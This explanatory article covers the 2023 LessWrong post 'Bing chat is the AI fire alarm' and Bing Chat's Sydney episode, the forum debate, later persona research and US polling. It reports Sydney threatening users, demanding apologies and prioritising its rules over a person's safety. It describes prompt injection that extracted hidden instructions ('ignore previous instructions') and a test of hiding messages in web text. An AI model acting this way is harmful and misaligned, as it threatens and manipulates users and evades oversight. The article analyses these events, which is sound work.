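# "Bing chat is the AI fire alarm": the 2023 LessWrong post and what followed from it

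## What Bing Chat did in February 2023, and why

In February 2023, a user called Ratios published *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Ratios argued that somebody ought to start panicking in public while everyone else stayed calm, because Microsoft's new search chatbot was so intelligent and the emotional character it presented was so suspicious.

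The term "fire alarm" in the post's title comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who used it to mean a signal that makes it socially acceptable to act on a danger, regardless of the signal's value as evidence. Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and later renamed Copilot. It ran on a large language model from OpenAI, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT ten weeks before Bing Chat's launch.

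Developers build such a chatbot in stages. They first train a model on a vast body of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. This base model has no settled character and will continue a quarrel as readily as a recipe. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, such as sample dialogues in which an assistant answers politely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's own answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Sample dialogues only show the model good answers, while RLHF also discourages the bad answers it actually gives, including ones nobody anticipated.

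### The first ten days

At launch, Microsoft said only that Bing Chat ran on a "next-generation" OpenAI model that was more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. It opened the chat to people on a waiting list and planned to extend it to millions within weeks.

The next day, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions by asking it to ignore its previous instructions and write out what stood at the beginning of the document above, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). This technique, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the company's instructions and the user's messages as one continuous text and has no reliable way to determine which instructions take priority. On 9 February Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, obtained the same list by posing as a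 developer at OpenAI. The list gave the chatbot the code name Sydney, which it was not to disclose. The instructions called for positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging replies, and described the rules themselves as confidential and permanent. On 14 February Microsoft confirmed that the list was genuine. According to the company's statement, as carried by BGR, Sydney was the internal code name of an earlier chat project that Microsoft had been testing in India.

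On 12 February, Bing Chat argued with a user about what year it was. The user had asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in the English town of Blackpool, and the chatbot answered that the film was not out yet. *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) quotes the chatbot giving the date as 12 February 2023 while placing December 2022 in the future. When the user objected, the chatbot resolved the contradiction by wrongly changing the current year to 2022. It then defended the mistake, suggesting that the user's phone might have a virus, calling the user unreasonable and stubborn, and saying the user had "not been a good user". The programmer Simon Willison (2023) reprinted long stretches of the exchange in *Bing*. It ended with the chatbot demanding that the user apologise, change the subject or come back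 with a better attitude, and offering a button below the message for admitting the error.

Two days later von Hagen asked Bing Chat what it knew about him. The chatbot ran a search and listed his public details correctly. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* quotes it as calling him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". Willison printed a harsher reply, so von Hagen probably asked more than once. In that reply, the chatbot said its rules mattered more than not harming him, promised not to harm him unless he harmed it first, and warned that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. Von Hagen had invited some of this by asking directly which mattered more, protecting the rules from him or not harming him.

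Other testers recorded their own examples that week. Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, recorded the chatbot threatening blackmail and then deleting its messages. It told journalists at The Verge that it had spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) pointed out that it almost certainly could not do this. The chatbot also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to NPR's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*.

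The best-known conversation took place on the evening of 14 February and lasted more than two hours. Kevin Roose (2023) described it in the New York Times two days later, in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, and published the transcript, which shows the chatbot's character changing gradually. Early on, Roose asked whether it would like to change any of its rules, and it answered that it trusted the Bing team. He asked what caused it stress, then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a personality that its owner hides. The chatbot at first mostly rejected the idea, saying that it was just a chat mode with nothing to repress, though perhaps it did have such a side. Roose then asked it to tap into that side and be as unfiltered as possible. The chatbot only then produced the famous lines about being tired of its rules and wanting to be free, powerful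 and alive, and it prefaced them with a reminder that this was an experiment and "not the real me".

When Roose pressed further, the chatbot wrote that its shadow self would want to engineer a deadly virus and steal nuclear access codes. A safety filter deleted that message at once. After about an hour, the chatbot said that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with Roose. It kept returning to the subject and insisted that his marriage was unhappy. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and links, then went back to talking about love.

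Microsoft responded on 15 February with a review of the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*. It reported that 71% of testers had given the AI answers a thumbs-up, but conceded that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone it was not supposed to have. Two days later, in another post with the same heading, Microsoft limited conversations to 5 turns (one question and its reply per turn) and each user to 50 turns a day. It noted that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

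The caps angered users, and Microsoft soon began to ease them. On 21 February it raised them to 6 turns per session and 60 a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, posted the same day, announced a test of a setting for more precise or more creative answers. The limits reached 10 and 120 on 8 March, according to an announcement that Digital Trends reproduced. By the end of the month they stood at 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported limits of 30 and 300 on 1 June.

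### Why the chatbot behaved this way

Microsoft gave two reasons for the chatbot's behavior in its review of the first week. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model tended to reflect the tone people used with it. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love. He said more generally that the further a user teases a model down "a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality.

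Both effects make sense given how such a chatbot works. At each turn, the model receives one long text containing the hidden instructions, any search results, and everything the user and the model have written so far. It then generates a likely continuation. Its own earlier replies affect what kind of text it predicts, so a small early error can grow. If the chatbot has already insisted that the year is 2022, it is likely to keep insisting, and after three indignant replies a fourth is more likely than an apology. An article preserved by the AI Incident Database compares the process to improvised theatre, where a player accepts a partner's premise and builds on it. Roose supplied the premise of a hidden self with dark desires, and the model built on that. Roose also thought this was a possible explanation, along with the science fiction about machines seducing humans that the model had presumably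 been trained on.

Conversation length can't fully explain the behavior, though. The harsher reply to von Hagen seems to have been the first in a fresh conversation, since it opens with a greeting that the leaked rules reserved for the beginning. Before answering, the chatbot searched for von Hagen's name and then "Bing Chat", and its reply mentions his tweets about its rules. The model was therefore continuing a text that contained a machine with secret rules, the person who had exposed them, and a request to choose between the rules and that person's safety, so it is not surprising that it produced a threat.

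Reading its own replies back does not fully explain Bing Chat's behavior, because ChatGPT did the same, and millions of people had been provoking it since November without getting anything like Sydney. Willison suggested on 15 February that the two had been trained differently. The long list of written rules looked to him like a substitute for RLHF. Perhaps, he thought, Microsoft had described how the bot should behave, attached the description to a new OpenAI model and released it.

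Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, developed a fuller version of this idea on 17 February. Branwen proposed that Bing Chat was an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, rather than a variant of ChatGPT. On this account, Microsoft had fine-tuned the model in a hurry on sample dialogues, possibly including data from its older chatbots, with little or no RLHF. Such a model would be cleverer than ChatGPT but also closer to a base model, so it would more easily adopt whatever character a conversation suggested, and its errors would build up as the conversation went on. Live search made the model less predictable. As the press took up the story, searches brought reports about Sydney into the prompt. Because the model's instructions also called it Sydney, reading accounts of a vengeful chatbot by that name could lead it to act like one.

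Branwen had some evidence for this. In Microsoft's launch presentation, Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible AI engineering, had described how Microsoft prepared the model. Branwen found ordinary fine-tuning in that description but nothing resembling ChatGPT's training. The presentation also covered a separate classifier for blocking obviously harmful text such as violence. That fits the Roose transcript fairly well, since something deleted the message about viruses and nuclear codes but let through an hour of unwanted romantic messages. Mikhail Parakhin, a senior figure on the Bing team, wrote on Twitter that the chatbot had evolved gradually from a system built on an older model and now used the best one OpenAI had produced. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing the integration without more training.

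Some readers objected that the leaked rules were enough to explain the hostility, since they told the chatbot to guard its instructions and resist manipulation. Branwen argued that the model had invented parts of the leaks and left out sample dialogues that were in the real prompt. Microsoft confirmed the list of rules, so the leaks are hard to dismiss as fakes, but they may well have been incomplete.

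Another objection was that Sydney was hardly sycophantic, whereas a paper by the AI company Anthropic had found that large models tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with the user. But the reader who raised this had also tried to reproduce the result on OpenAI's models, and had found sycophancy in some of the fine-tuned models and none of the base models. If that pattern held for Bing, Sydney's quarrelsomeness would support Branwen's view. Branwen doubted that the trait was so clear-cut in either direction, because by most reports Sydney was polite enough until somebody started an argument.

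On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using the model all along. GeekWire quoted Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, telling testers that they had been using "an early version" of it for five weeks. *Confirmed*, a copy of Mehdi's announcement on a users' forum, has slightly different wording but also says that Bing ran on GPT-4 customised for search. Branwen had identified the model correctly, even though an anonymous informant had said it was a different one.

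How Microsoft trained the model is less certain. Branwen came to regard the absence of RLHF as confirmed, but the Wall Street Journal's report mentions more training without specifying the kind, and Microsoft's February and March posts do not describe the training. "Little or no RLHF" is therefore still an inference, though a good one, because it explains why a stronger model behaved so much worse than ChatGPT. Whether it is true also affects how alarming the episode should look. If Microsoft skipped most of the RLHF, Sydney shows what can happen when a release is rushed, but provides little evidence about whether RLHF stops working as models grow.

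### Accident or strategy

Ratios suspected that the childlike persona hid a sophisticated manipulator, while a commenter on the post blamed poor fine-tuning. In 2023, nobody could look inside the model to check. Researchers have since learned to make similar checks on other models, and Sydney is one of their standard examples.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up in two small open models. They recorded a model's internal activity as it answered questions under instructions that encouraged a trait and under instructions that discouraged it. The average difference gave them a direction in the model's activity, and measuring activity along that direction just before an answer begins helps to predict how strongly the answer will show the trait. They also found that fine-tuning can change traits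 unintentionally. Training on faulty mathematics, for example, could make a model more malicious. This finding is relevant to Branwen's hypothesis because it shows that careless fine-tuning can give a model an unpleasant character by accident. Anthropic's announcement of the work cited Sydney as an example of a chatbot's personality going wrong.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher, Michala and colleagues, 2026) studied how models drift within a single conversation. It mapped how three open models represent a few hundred characters, and found that these representations differ most in how close the character is to the usual helpful assistant. Help with coding kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or ones that pressed a model to reflect on its own nature, tended to move the models away from it, and bizarre or harmful replies became more likely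 as they moved. Roose's questions about stress, rules and a shadow self pressed Bing to reflect on its own nature in this way.

Neither group tested Bing's model or looked for a hidden strategy, so they cannot rule one out. But they show that poor training and a certain kind of conversation are enough to produce something like Sydney, so very little of Bing's behavior needs a hidden strategy to explain it. A manipulator trying to be liked would also have no obvious reason to demand an apology from someone looking for a cinema.

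Sydney's later reappearance supports the same conclusion. Branwen predicted in 2023 that the articles and screenshots would end up in the training data of future models, which would then be able to play the character. In August 2024 a Twitter user known as xlr8harder got Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, to produce a rant about Kevin Roose in Sydney's voice. Meta had no part in building Bing Chat, so the model had presumably learned the character from text about it.

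## The post's argument and the replies to it

### Fire alarms and warning shots

Yudkowsky explained what he meant by a fire alarm in a 2017 essay. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person keeps a calm face while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only calm faces.

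Yudkowsky pointed out that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, and he could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. People still leave when an alarm sounds because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. If he is right, people who hesitate over smoke mainly fear embarrassment, and better evidence of fire would do little to get them to leave.

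Yudkowsky argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work, would never have an alarm of this kind. Even the people closest to a technology often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People can also explain away almost any achievement. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky therefore expected every sign to remain open to dispute until somebody was running an AGI. He thought any earlier public panic would rest on terrible reasoning and concern fairly trivial dangers.

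Writers on AI risk often use "fire alarm" and "warning shot" interchangeably, but the distinction is useful. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could persuade people to take greater dangers seriously. A fire alarm can prompt action from people who already believe in the danger but are waiting until it is acceptable to act. *Warning shot*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, defines a fire alarm as a sign that creates common knowledge of a threat to humanity's survival. Its definition of a warning shot is stricter than usual, requiring an actual global catastrophe that makes people more worried about later ones.

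Branwen, who treats the two terms as equivalent, doubts that either kind of event will settle anything. According to *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), nothing bad happens in a warning shot, because otherwise people would call it a disaster. Each observer then decides whether a harmless incident counts as a warning, and anyone who already doubted the danger can call it a minor bug. Someone who promises to worry after a warning shot is therefore only promising to believe in the danger once something has convinced them of it. People could avoid this circularity by saying in advance what event would change their minds, but Branwen complains that they rarely do.

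### What Ratios argued

*Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* appeared at 06:51 UTC on 17 February 2023, the day after Roose's article, and drew 63 comments. It had 113 points in a list of posts on a 2024 copy of *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, an earlier LessWrong post that collected screenshots of the chatbot's outbursts. The highest-scoring post on that list had 618.

Ratios labelled the post "Mostly speculative" and began by saying that he or she hoped to start a "respectability cascade", in which one odd person's alarm makes it slightly safer for a more respectable person to speak up, which makes it safer for the next. Panicking in public can lower a person's status, but Ratios claimed to have none to lose.

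The argument begins with Bing Chat's intelligence. Ratios's main example, taken from Reddit, was a question about a married couple, Bob and Sandra, that asks whether Bob really loves dogs. Answering it well requires guessing what Bob thinks but does not say. Ratios believed that most children would get it wrong and that no text in the training data could have supplied the answer, and concluded that Bing must have a complex model of the world. The post also showed ChatGPT's answer, which Ratios considered much worse, and praised a piece of writing that Bing had produced for Ethan Mollick, a business professor.

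This is thin evidence for such a large claim. One commenter preferred ChatGPT's answer because the story doesn't describe how Bob said "Great!", and another thought the right answer was that Bob was probably just pleasing Sandra, stated with low confidence. Still, Ratios went on to infer correctly that Bing probably ran on GPT-4, which Microsoft confirmed in March. Ratios based this on the quality of the answers and on Microsoft's commercial incentive to use the best model it could get, since it was attacking Google's search business, which the post valued at more than a trillion dollars.

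To Ratios, Bing seemed cleverer than ChatGPT but also more naive, with childish emotional outbursts. Some people suspected that Microsoft had designed this persona for publicity. Ratios thought this unlikely, because the company already had plenty of attention and needed trust far more. If nobody had designed the persona, Ratios reasoned, it must have emerged from the model itself. Ratios added that people lower their guard with children, so a naive and emotional manner would disguise a sophisticated manipulator very well, and that many users already adored Sydney.

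The argument's weak point is the inference that the model may be a manipulator because its behavior would suit one. A trait can be useful for manipulation even if the model didn't adopt it for that reason, and the post offers little evidence beyond the impression that there was intelligence behind the outbursts.

The post's last two worries are about control. The first is that Bing could read the web. People speculated that it saw only a stored copy, which Ratios thought was a sensible precaution but possibly not enough. The second is that Microsoft limited the length of conversations, which Ratios took to mean that the company had no better way to restrain the model.

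A commenter on *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* added that even a chatbot that only reads the web can leave traces on it. Users paste its replies into web pages that it may later find, and its searches go into the user's search history. In principle, it could hide messages to itself in such text. The commenter tested this by asking Bing to hide the word "potato" in an explanation of how airplanes fly. Bing wrote five sentences, one beginning with A and four with T, and claimed that their first letters spelled "potato" backwards. Bing was far from able to hide a word this way, although the commenter later found that GPT-4 on OpenAI's own site did much better.

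Bing's ability and its likely basis in GPT-4 are evidence about how soon advanced AI will arrive, while its persona, web access and crude message limits are evidence about how dangerous that AI will be. A reader can accept either part of the argument without the other. Bing's likely basis in GPT-4 also weakens the case for expecting advanced AI sooner in one respect. A modified ChatGPT would have shown a large jump within about three months, whereas if Bing was GPT-4, the improvement took a whole generation of models, one that people had been expecting for some time.

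### Was Bing frightening in a new way?

That last point comes from the post's most persistent critic, a commenter who was puzzled that Bing was changing people's views. The critic agreed that Bing was scary, but "scary in expected ways". In the critic's view, it was about as intelligent as one would expect GPT-4 to be, or slightly less, and its character looked like an accident of shoddy fine-tuning. The critic thought Microsoft and OpenAI had been careless in releasing it and connecting it to the web, but that anyone who had watched users break ChatGPT's rules should already have expected this.

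On the persona, the critic distinguished between a model and the characters it plays. A language model can write a schemer's lines, as a novelist can, without having the schemer's aims. Users could still get Bing to drop Sydney and play other characters that made much less effort to be liked, which would be odd if the model had chosen Sydney to win people over. The critic added that they would think Bing less intelligent if it had picked this persona to manipulate people.

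Ratios answered with an incident that the post had linked to but not discussed. A user had removed the mention of Bing from a tweet about it and asked Bing to translate the rest into Ukrainian. Bing searched for the text without being asked, identified itself as the subject, and refused to translate the tweet on the grounds that it was offensive. Ratios had not expected this much agency from a language model.

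The critic thought Bing might have found the original tweet automatically, since it appeared to run a web search for most messages. Bing's hidden instructions were also to resist manipulation, and an older GPT-3 model refused too when the critic gave it a similar prompt. Ratios replied that the conversation log shows when Bing searches, and that it does not search every time. This shows that something in the message triggered a search, but not that Bing was suspicious. The critic thought the trigger might just be very sensitive.

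They also disagreed about Sydney's writing style. Ratios had never seen a human or GPT-3 write in such strings of short, repetitive sentences, and compared Sydney to a very intelligent alien child. The critic attributed the style to the GPT models' long-standing tendency to repeat text, combined with hasty fine-tuning, and admitted that this explanation involved a lot of assumptions. But the alternative required a model with goals of its own, which the critic would have expected to do something far worse than write oddly.

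By the end, the critic conceded that their first comment had been too strong, and that people who were new to these models could reasonably change their minds because of Bing. The critic was mainly frustrated with people who already knew the models and changed their minds anyway. When asked for a timeline, the critic gave a 10% chance of AGI within two to three years, 50% within ten to fifteen years and 90% by 2050. Ratios had written in a reply that the world would be on the verge of superintelligence within a year, but the critic did not expect this.

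A self-described layman in the same thread was the kind of newcomer the critic had in mind. The commenter had vaguely expected advanced AI around 2050, but moved that estimate to the 2020s after using ChatGPT in November, and to the next five years after Sydney. The commenter said November felt like a sled ride reaching a steeper slope and February felt like going off a cliff.

### Why two readers can react differently

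Another commenter objected that expected results still count as evidence. Bing could have fallen short of the trend and did not, so anyone with any doubt that scaling (improving models by making them larger and training them on more data) would keep working should now doubt it less and expect advanced AI sooner. The critic accepted the logic but called the effect "borderline trivial". The critic expected scaling to run into trouble eventually, perhaps because training data would run out or larger models would stop being worth their cost, but had never expected this as early as GPT-4.

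Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in response to evidence, shows how both can be right. The figures here are invented. Suppose that if scaling is going to continue for years, there is a 0.95 probability that Bing performs on trend. One reader is already 70% sure that scaling will continue. This reader also thinks that a stall would probably come later, so even if scaling is going to stall, the chance of Bing performing on trend is 0.7. After seeing Bing perform on trend, the reader's confidence in scaling becomes

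(0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.665 / 0.875 = 0.76.

So this reader moves from 70% to 76%. A second reader is only 30% sure that scaling will continue, and thinks that a stall would most likely have shown up already, so gives on-trend performance a probability of just 0.2 in that case. The same evidence then gives

(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.425 = 0.67.

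The second reader goes from 30% to 67%, which might well feel like going off a cliff. Most of that change comes from the 0.2. If the second reader had also used 0.7, the result would have been only 37%. How much Bing should change someone's estimate therefore depends heavily on what they thought a stall would look like, and people who had not followed the field had little reason to think a stall would come late. The calculation concerns only whether models will keep improving, so it doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

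### Can a text predictor be dangerous?

One commenter, who was new to the forum and had a light background in machine learning, was 99% sure that no chatbot of this type could ever be an agent or a danger, because it only predicts the next words. The commenter thought people who saw intentions in Bing were treating a program as a person.

One commenter replied that predicting words describes only a system's output. If someone locked a person in a room and let them communicate only by giving probabilities for the next word, that person would still have thoughts and goals. The format of a language model's output therefore cannot settle whether the model has them. Elsewhere in the thread, two commenters argued at length about mesa-optimizers, systems that arise inside a model during training and pursue their own goals. They could not agree on what counts as one or whether any exist yet.

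One commenter made a more practical argument, that a chatbot could be part of a system that acts in the world even if the chatbot itself only predicts text. Someone could ask it what an agent with internet access would do next, carry out the answer, report the result back and repeat. A short script could run this loop automatically and very fast. The commenter thought Bing was too weak for such an agent to be very dangerous, and later added a note pointing to Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT, two programs that put the idea into practice.

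The loop is the better answer because it holds whether or not the newcomer's premise is true. The newcomer found the replies more convincing than the post, but still not convincing enough, and complained that the post's supporters kept looking for examples of strange character when they should have been looking for powerful reasoning. The criticism is reasonable, since the most memorable evidence in *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* is about personality rather than the danger its title refers to.

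Another commenter thought Bing's failure probably revealed nothing new about how hard it will be to align future models, meaning to make them pursue what their developers intend. The commenter thought the most likely causes were poor testing and a poor safety culture at Microsoft, OpenAI or both, and wanted OpenAI to publish an account of its part. Two days earlier, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* had raised the more worrying possibility that such failures might be harder to remove from larger and more capable models. It seems likely that Microsoft used little or no RLHF. If so, nobody had seriously tried to remove the failures, and we can't learn from Bing which view is right.

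Commenters also disagreed about whether an alarm needs good evidence. One said the alarm had been ringing for years and Bing was when many people first heard it. The critic worried that people frightened by a hostile character would focus on the wrong problem and demand the wrong solutions. A third commenter denied that Bing was intelligent or had a real character, but welcomed the fuss because people who believed those things would support more caution and regulation. This last view fits Yudkowsky's idea of an alarm best, since an alarm can get people out of a building even when there is no fire. But the commenters did not respond as a crowd would to an alarm, because they could not agree on whether Bing was intelligent or whether it was time to act.

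### Two assessments from outside the thread

In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, published on 28 February, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, asked whether Bing's behavior was an early sign of the catastrophic risks he had written about. He answered yes and no, relying on tweets and articles because he had no access to the chatbot. His "no" was close to the critic's position. He thought that Bing was probably acting out a kind of story it had seen before, that its developers could perhaps fix this easily with more of the training ChatGPT had received, and that Bing did not remotely threaten a global catastrophe.

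He answered "yes" mainly because companies were racing to build ever larger "digital brains" with very little idea of what was going on inside them, and nobody could clearly explain why Bing behaved as it did. Sydney's personality had little to do with his answer. If companies kept working this way, he expected them eventually to build systems capable of defeating humanity and perhaps to rush those to customers too.

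80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, drew a more reassuring conclusion from similar facts in *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* (2023). It worried most about AI systems that have goals and make plans to achieve them, which gives them a reason to seek power, and it doubted that Bing had goals in that sense. It compared the launch to the release of a video game full of bugs. It argued that Bing showed companies in a race may release products before they are ready, but was weak evidence of what they would do with a system that could kill people, because their incentive to be careful should grow with the danger.

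This reassurance depends on companies being able to tell when a system has become dangerous, which Karnofsky doubted. 80,000 Hours thought people were unlikely to build something catastrophically dangerous by accident, but took the possibility seriously. Karnofsky has the stronger case here, since Microsoft had tested Bing before launch and was still surprised by its behavior in long conversations.

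Karnofsky also expected Bing to become less weird, and warned that this might falsely reassure people, because a company can change how a model behaves without understanding it. Branwen thought in 2024 that something like this had happened, arguing in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that Microsoft's patches had left the underlying problems in place, while Sydney's threats had become a joke that people set to music and turned into memes.

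## Surveys and forecasts before and after

The self-described layman in the thread expected news of Sydney to spread far beyond LessWrong. The commenter wrote that the general public still knew almost nothing about these systems, but that journalists had just spent three days with Bing and were scared enough to make everybody else pay attention. Pollsters questioned Americans about AI before and after February 2023, so there is some evidence on whether this happened.

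Polls measure what people think in private, so they are an imperfect test of whether Bing chat was a fire alarm. A fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense gets people to act on a worry they already have, which could happen without any change in poll results. But Ratios also wanted readers to believe that something new and frightening had happened. If Sydney persuaded many people of that, their poll answers should have changed.

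### Public opinion in the United States

Many Americans were worried about AI before Bing Chat launched. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked 805 adults by telephone between 26 and 30 January 2023 how worried they were that intelligent machines might one day "pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Of these, 25% were very worried and 30% somewhat worried, a total of 55%, up from 44% in 2015. People who followed AI news closely were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. Sydney therefore can't have introduced the public to the idea that AI might destroy humanity.

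The best repeated series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked since December 2022 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Dates of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
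| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The samples were 11,004 adults in December 2022 (Pew Research Center, 2023), 11,201 in summer 2023 and 3,488 in the latest survey. In November 2021, when Pew used slightly different wording, 37% were more concerned than excited. So concern hardly changed for a year, rose by 14 points in less than eight months, and then stayed about level for three years.

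The jump's timing is consistent with Sydney having caused it, but comparing December with August cannot separate Sydney's effect from those of other events. In those months, OpenAI released GPT-4, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned about AI. ChatGPT was also becoming part of ordinary life. To isolate Sydney's effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question in early February and again before GPT-4 appeared on 14 March, or to compare people who had read about Sydney with similar people who had not. None of these polls did either. The same problem affects MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023), which reports that the share of adults who thought AI was safe and secure fell nine points between November 2022 and July 2023, to 39%.

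In Pew Research Center's breakdowns, the rise in concern looks more like a general change of mood than a reaction to one story. According to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. According to Pew's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, it rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. If reading Sydney's transcripts had been the main cause, concern should probably have risen most among people who followed AI closely. This comparison is loose, because some people moved from one group to the other as they heard more.

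The public paid more attention to AI, as the layman predicted, but the share who had heard a lot about it rose only from 26% to 33%.

### Polls taken in the weeks after Sydney

The polling company Morning Consult happened to survey 2,205 adults on 17–19 February, just after Roose's article appeared. *AI-Powered Search Engines Driving Concerns Over Accuracy, Bias* reports that 63% worried that AI would encourage harmful behavior, nearly two thirds were concerned that it could learn to function independently of humans, and about three in four were concerned about their personal data. Morning Consult's article mentions Bing's threats but gives no earlier figures, so it doesn't show whether people had become more worried since the start of the month.

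Other polls suggest that much of the public was barely aware of chatbots. Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023), published on 9 March, found that only half of adults had heard at least something about them. About three in ten said they would switch search engines to get one with AI. *Artificial Intelligence Survey Results* (Clermont, 2023), published the same day, reported that half of the 1,326 voters in a Change Research poll had never heard of ChatGPT. In the same poll, 40% viewed Microsoft favorably and 25% unfavorably, the same margin as Google's, so any damage Sydney did to Microsoft's reputation was not obvious.

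One poll did ask about Bing's behavior, but only among people who dealt with technology or business decisions at work. Morning Consult (2023) surveyed 597 of them on 15–16 March for NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies. A quarter had heard about Bing's "strange or creepy" responses, 30% about its multiple personalities, and 52% about positive search experiences. Asked how they felt about Microsoft's new AI apps for office work, 55% chose "optimistic" and 18% "concerned".

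The general public had presumably heard less about Sydney than this group. Even if a quarter of adults had heard of it, more than half of that quarter would have had to change their answer for Sydney alone to produce Pew's 14-point rise. That seems unlikely. Sydney could have had an indirect effect, for example by making editors more interested in AI risk, but a poll can't detect that.

Concern about extinction did not keep rising through 2023 either. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question with 1,989 adults on 20 November, the total was 43%. Monmouth's January figure was higher, at 55%, but the two pollsters used different wording and methods, so the difference doesn't show that concern fell by April.

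Americans are still wary of AI, and young adults have become more so. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, up from 42% in summer 2023. Among people aged 50 to 64, the figure fell from 59% to 47%. Among all adults, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Because more than three years of news came between Sydney and this survey, the results are even weaker evidence of Sydney's effect.

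### Researchers and forecasters

AI researchers also changed their expectations. In 2022, and again fourteen months later in October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues, using mostly identical questions. Both surveys asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

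To get the 2023 figure, AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a probability curve to each of the 1,714 answers and averaged the curves. The thirteen-year shift is striking because researchers' expected date had moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, a comparison the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*.

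The exact years deserve little weight, though. The researchers also estimated when all occupations would become fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same thing, and gave that a 50% chance only by 2116. Both dates moved earlier between the surveys, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size. The 2023 survey also drew on six venues instead of two, so it covered a partly different group of researchers. The surveys can't isolate the cause of the change, because the period between them includes the release of ChatGPT and everything that happened between Pew's first two polls.

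Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, should be more useful for dating a change, since users can revise their forecasts at any time. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written soon after GPT-4 came out, covers two of its questions. One concerns "weak" AGI, a single system that can, among other things, solve mathematics problems from a college entrance exam and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The forecast for this had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in a year. The other question adds harder tests, such as assembling a car from instructions, and its forecast had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031.

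These changes are large, but they cover a whole year, and the forecasts had started to fall steeply in 2022, before Bing Chat existed. The changes therefore can't show how much Bing contributed in February.

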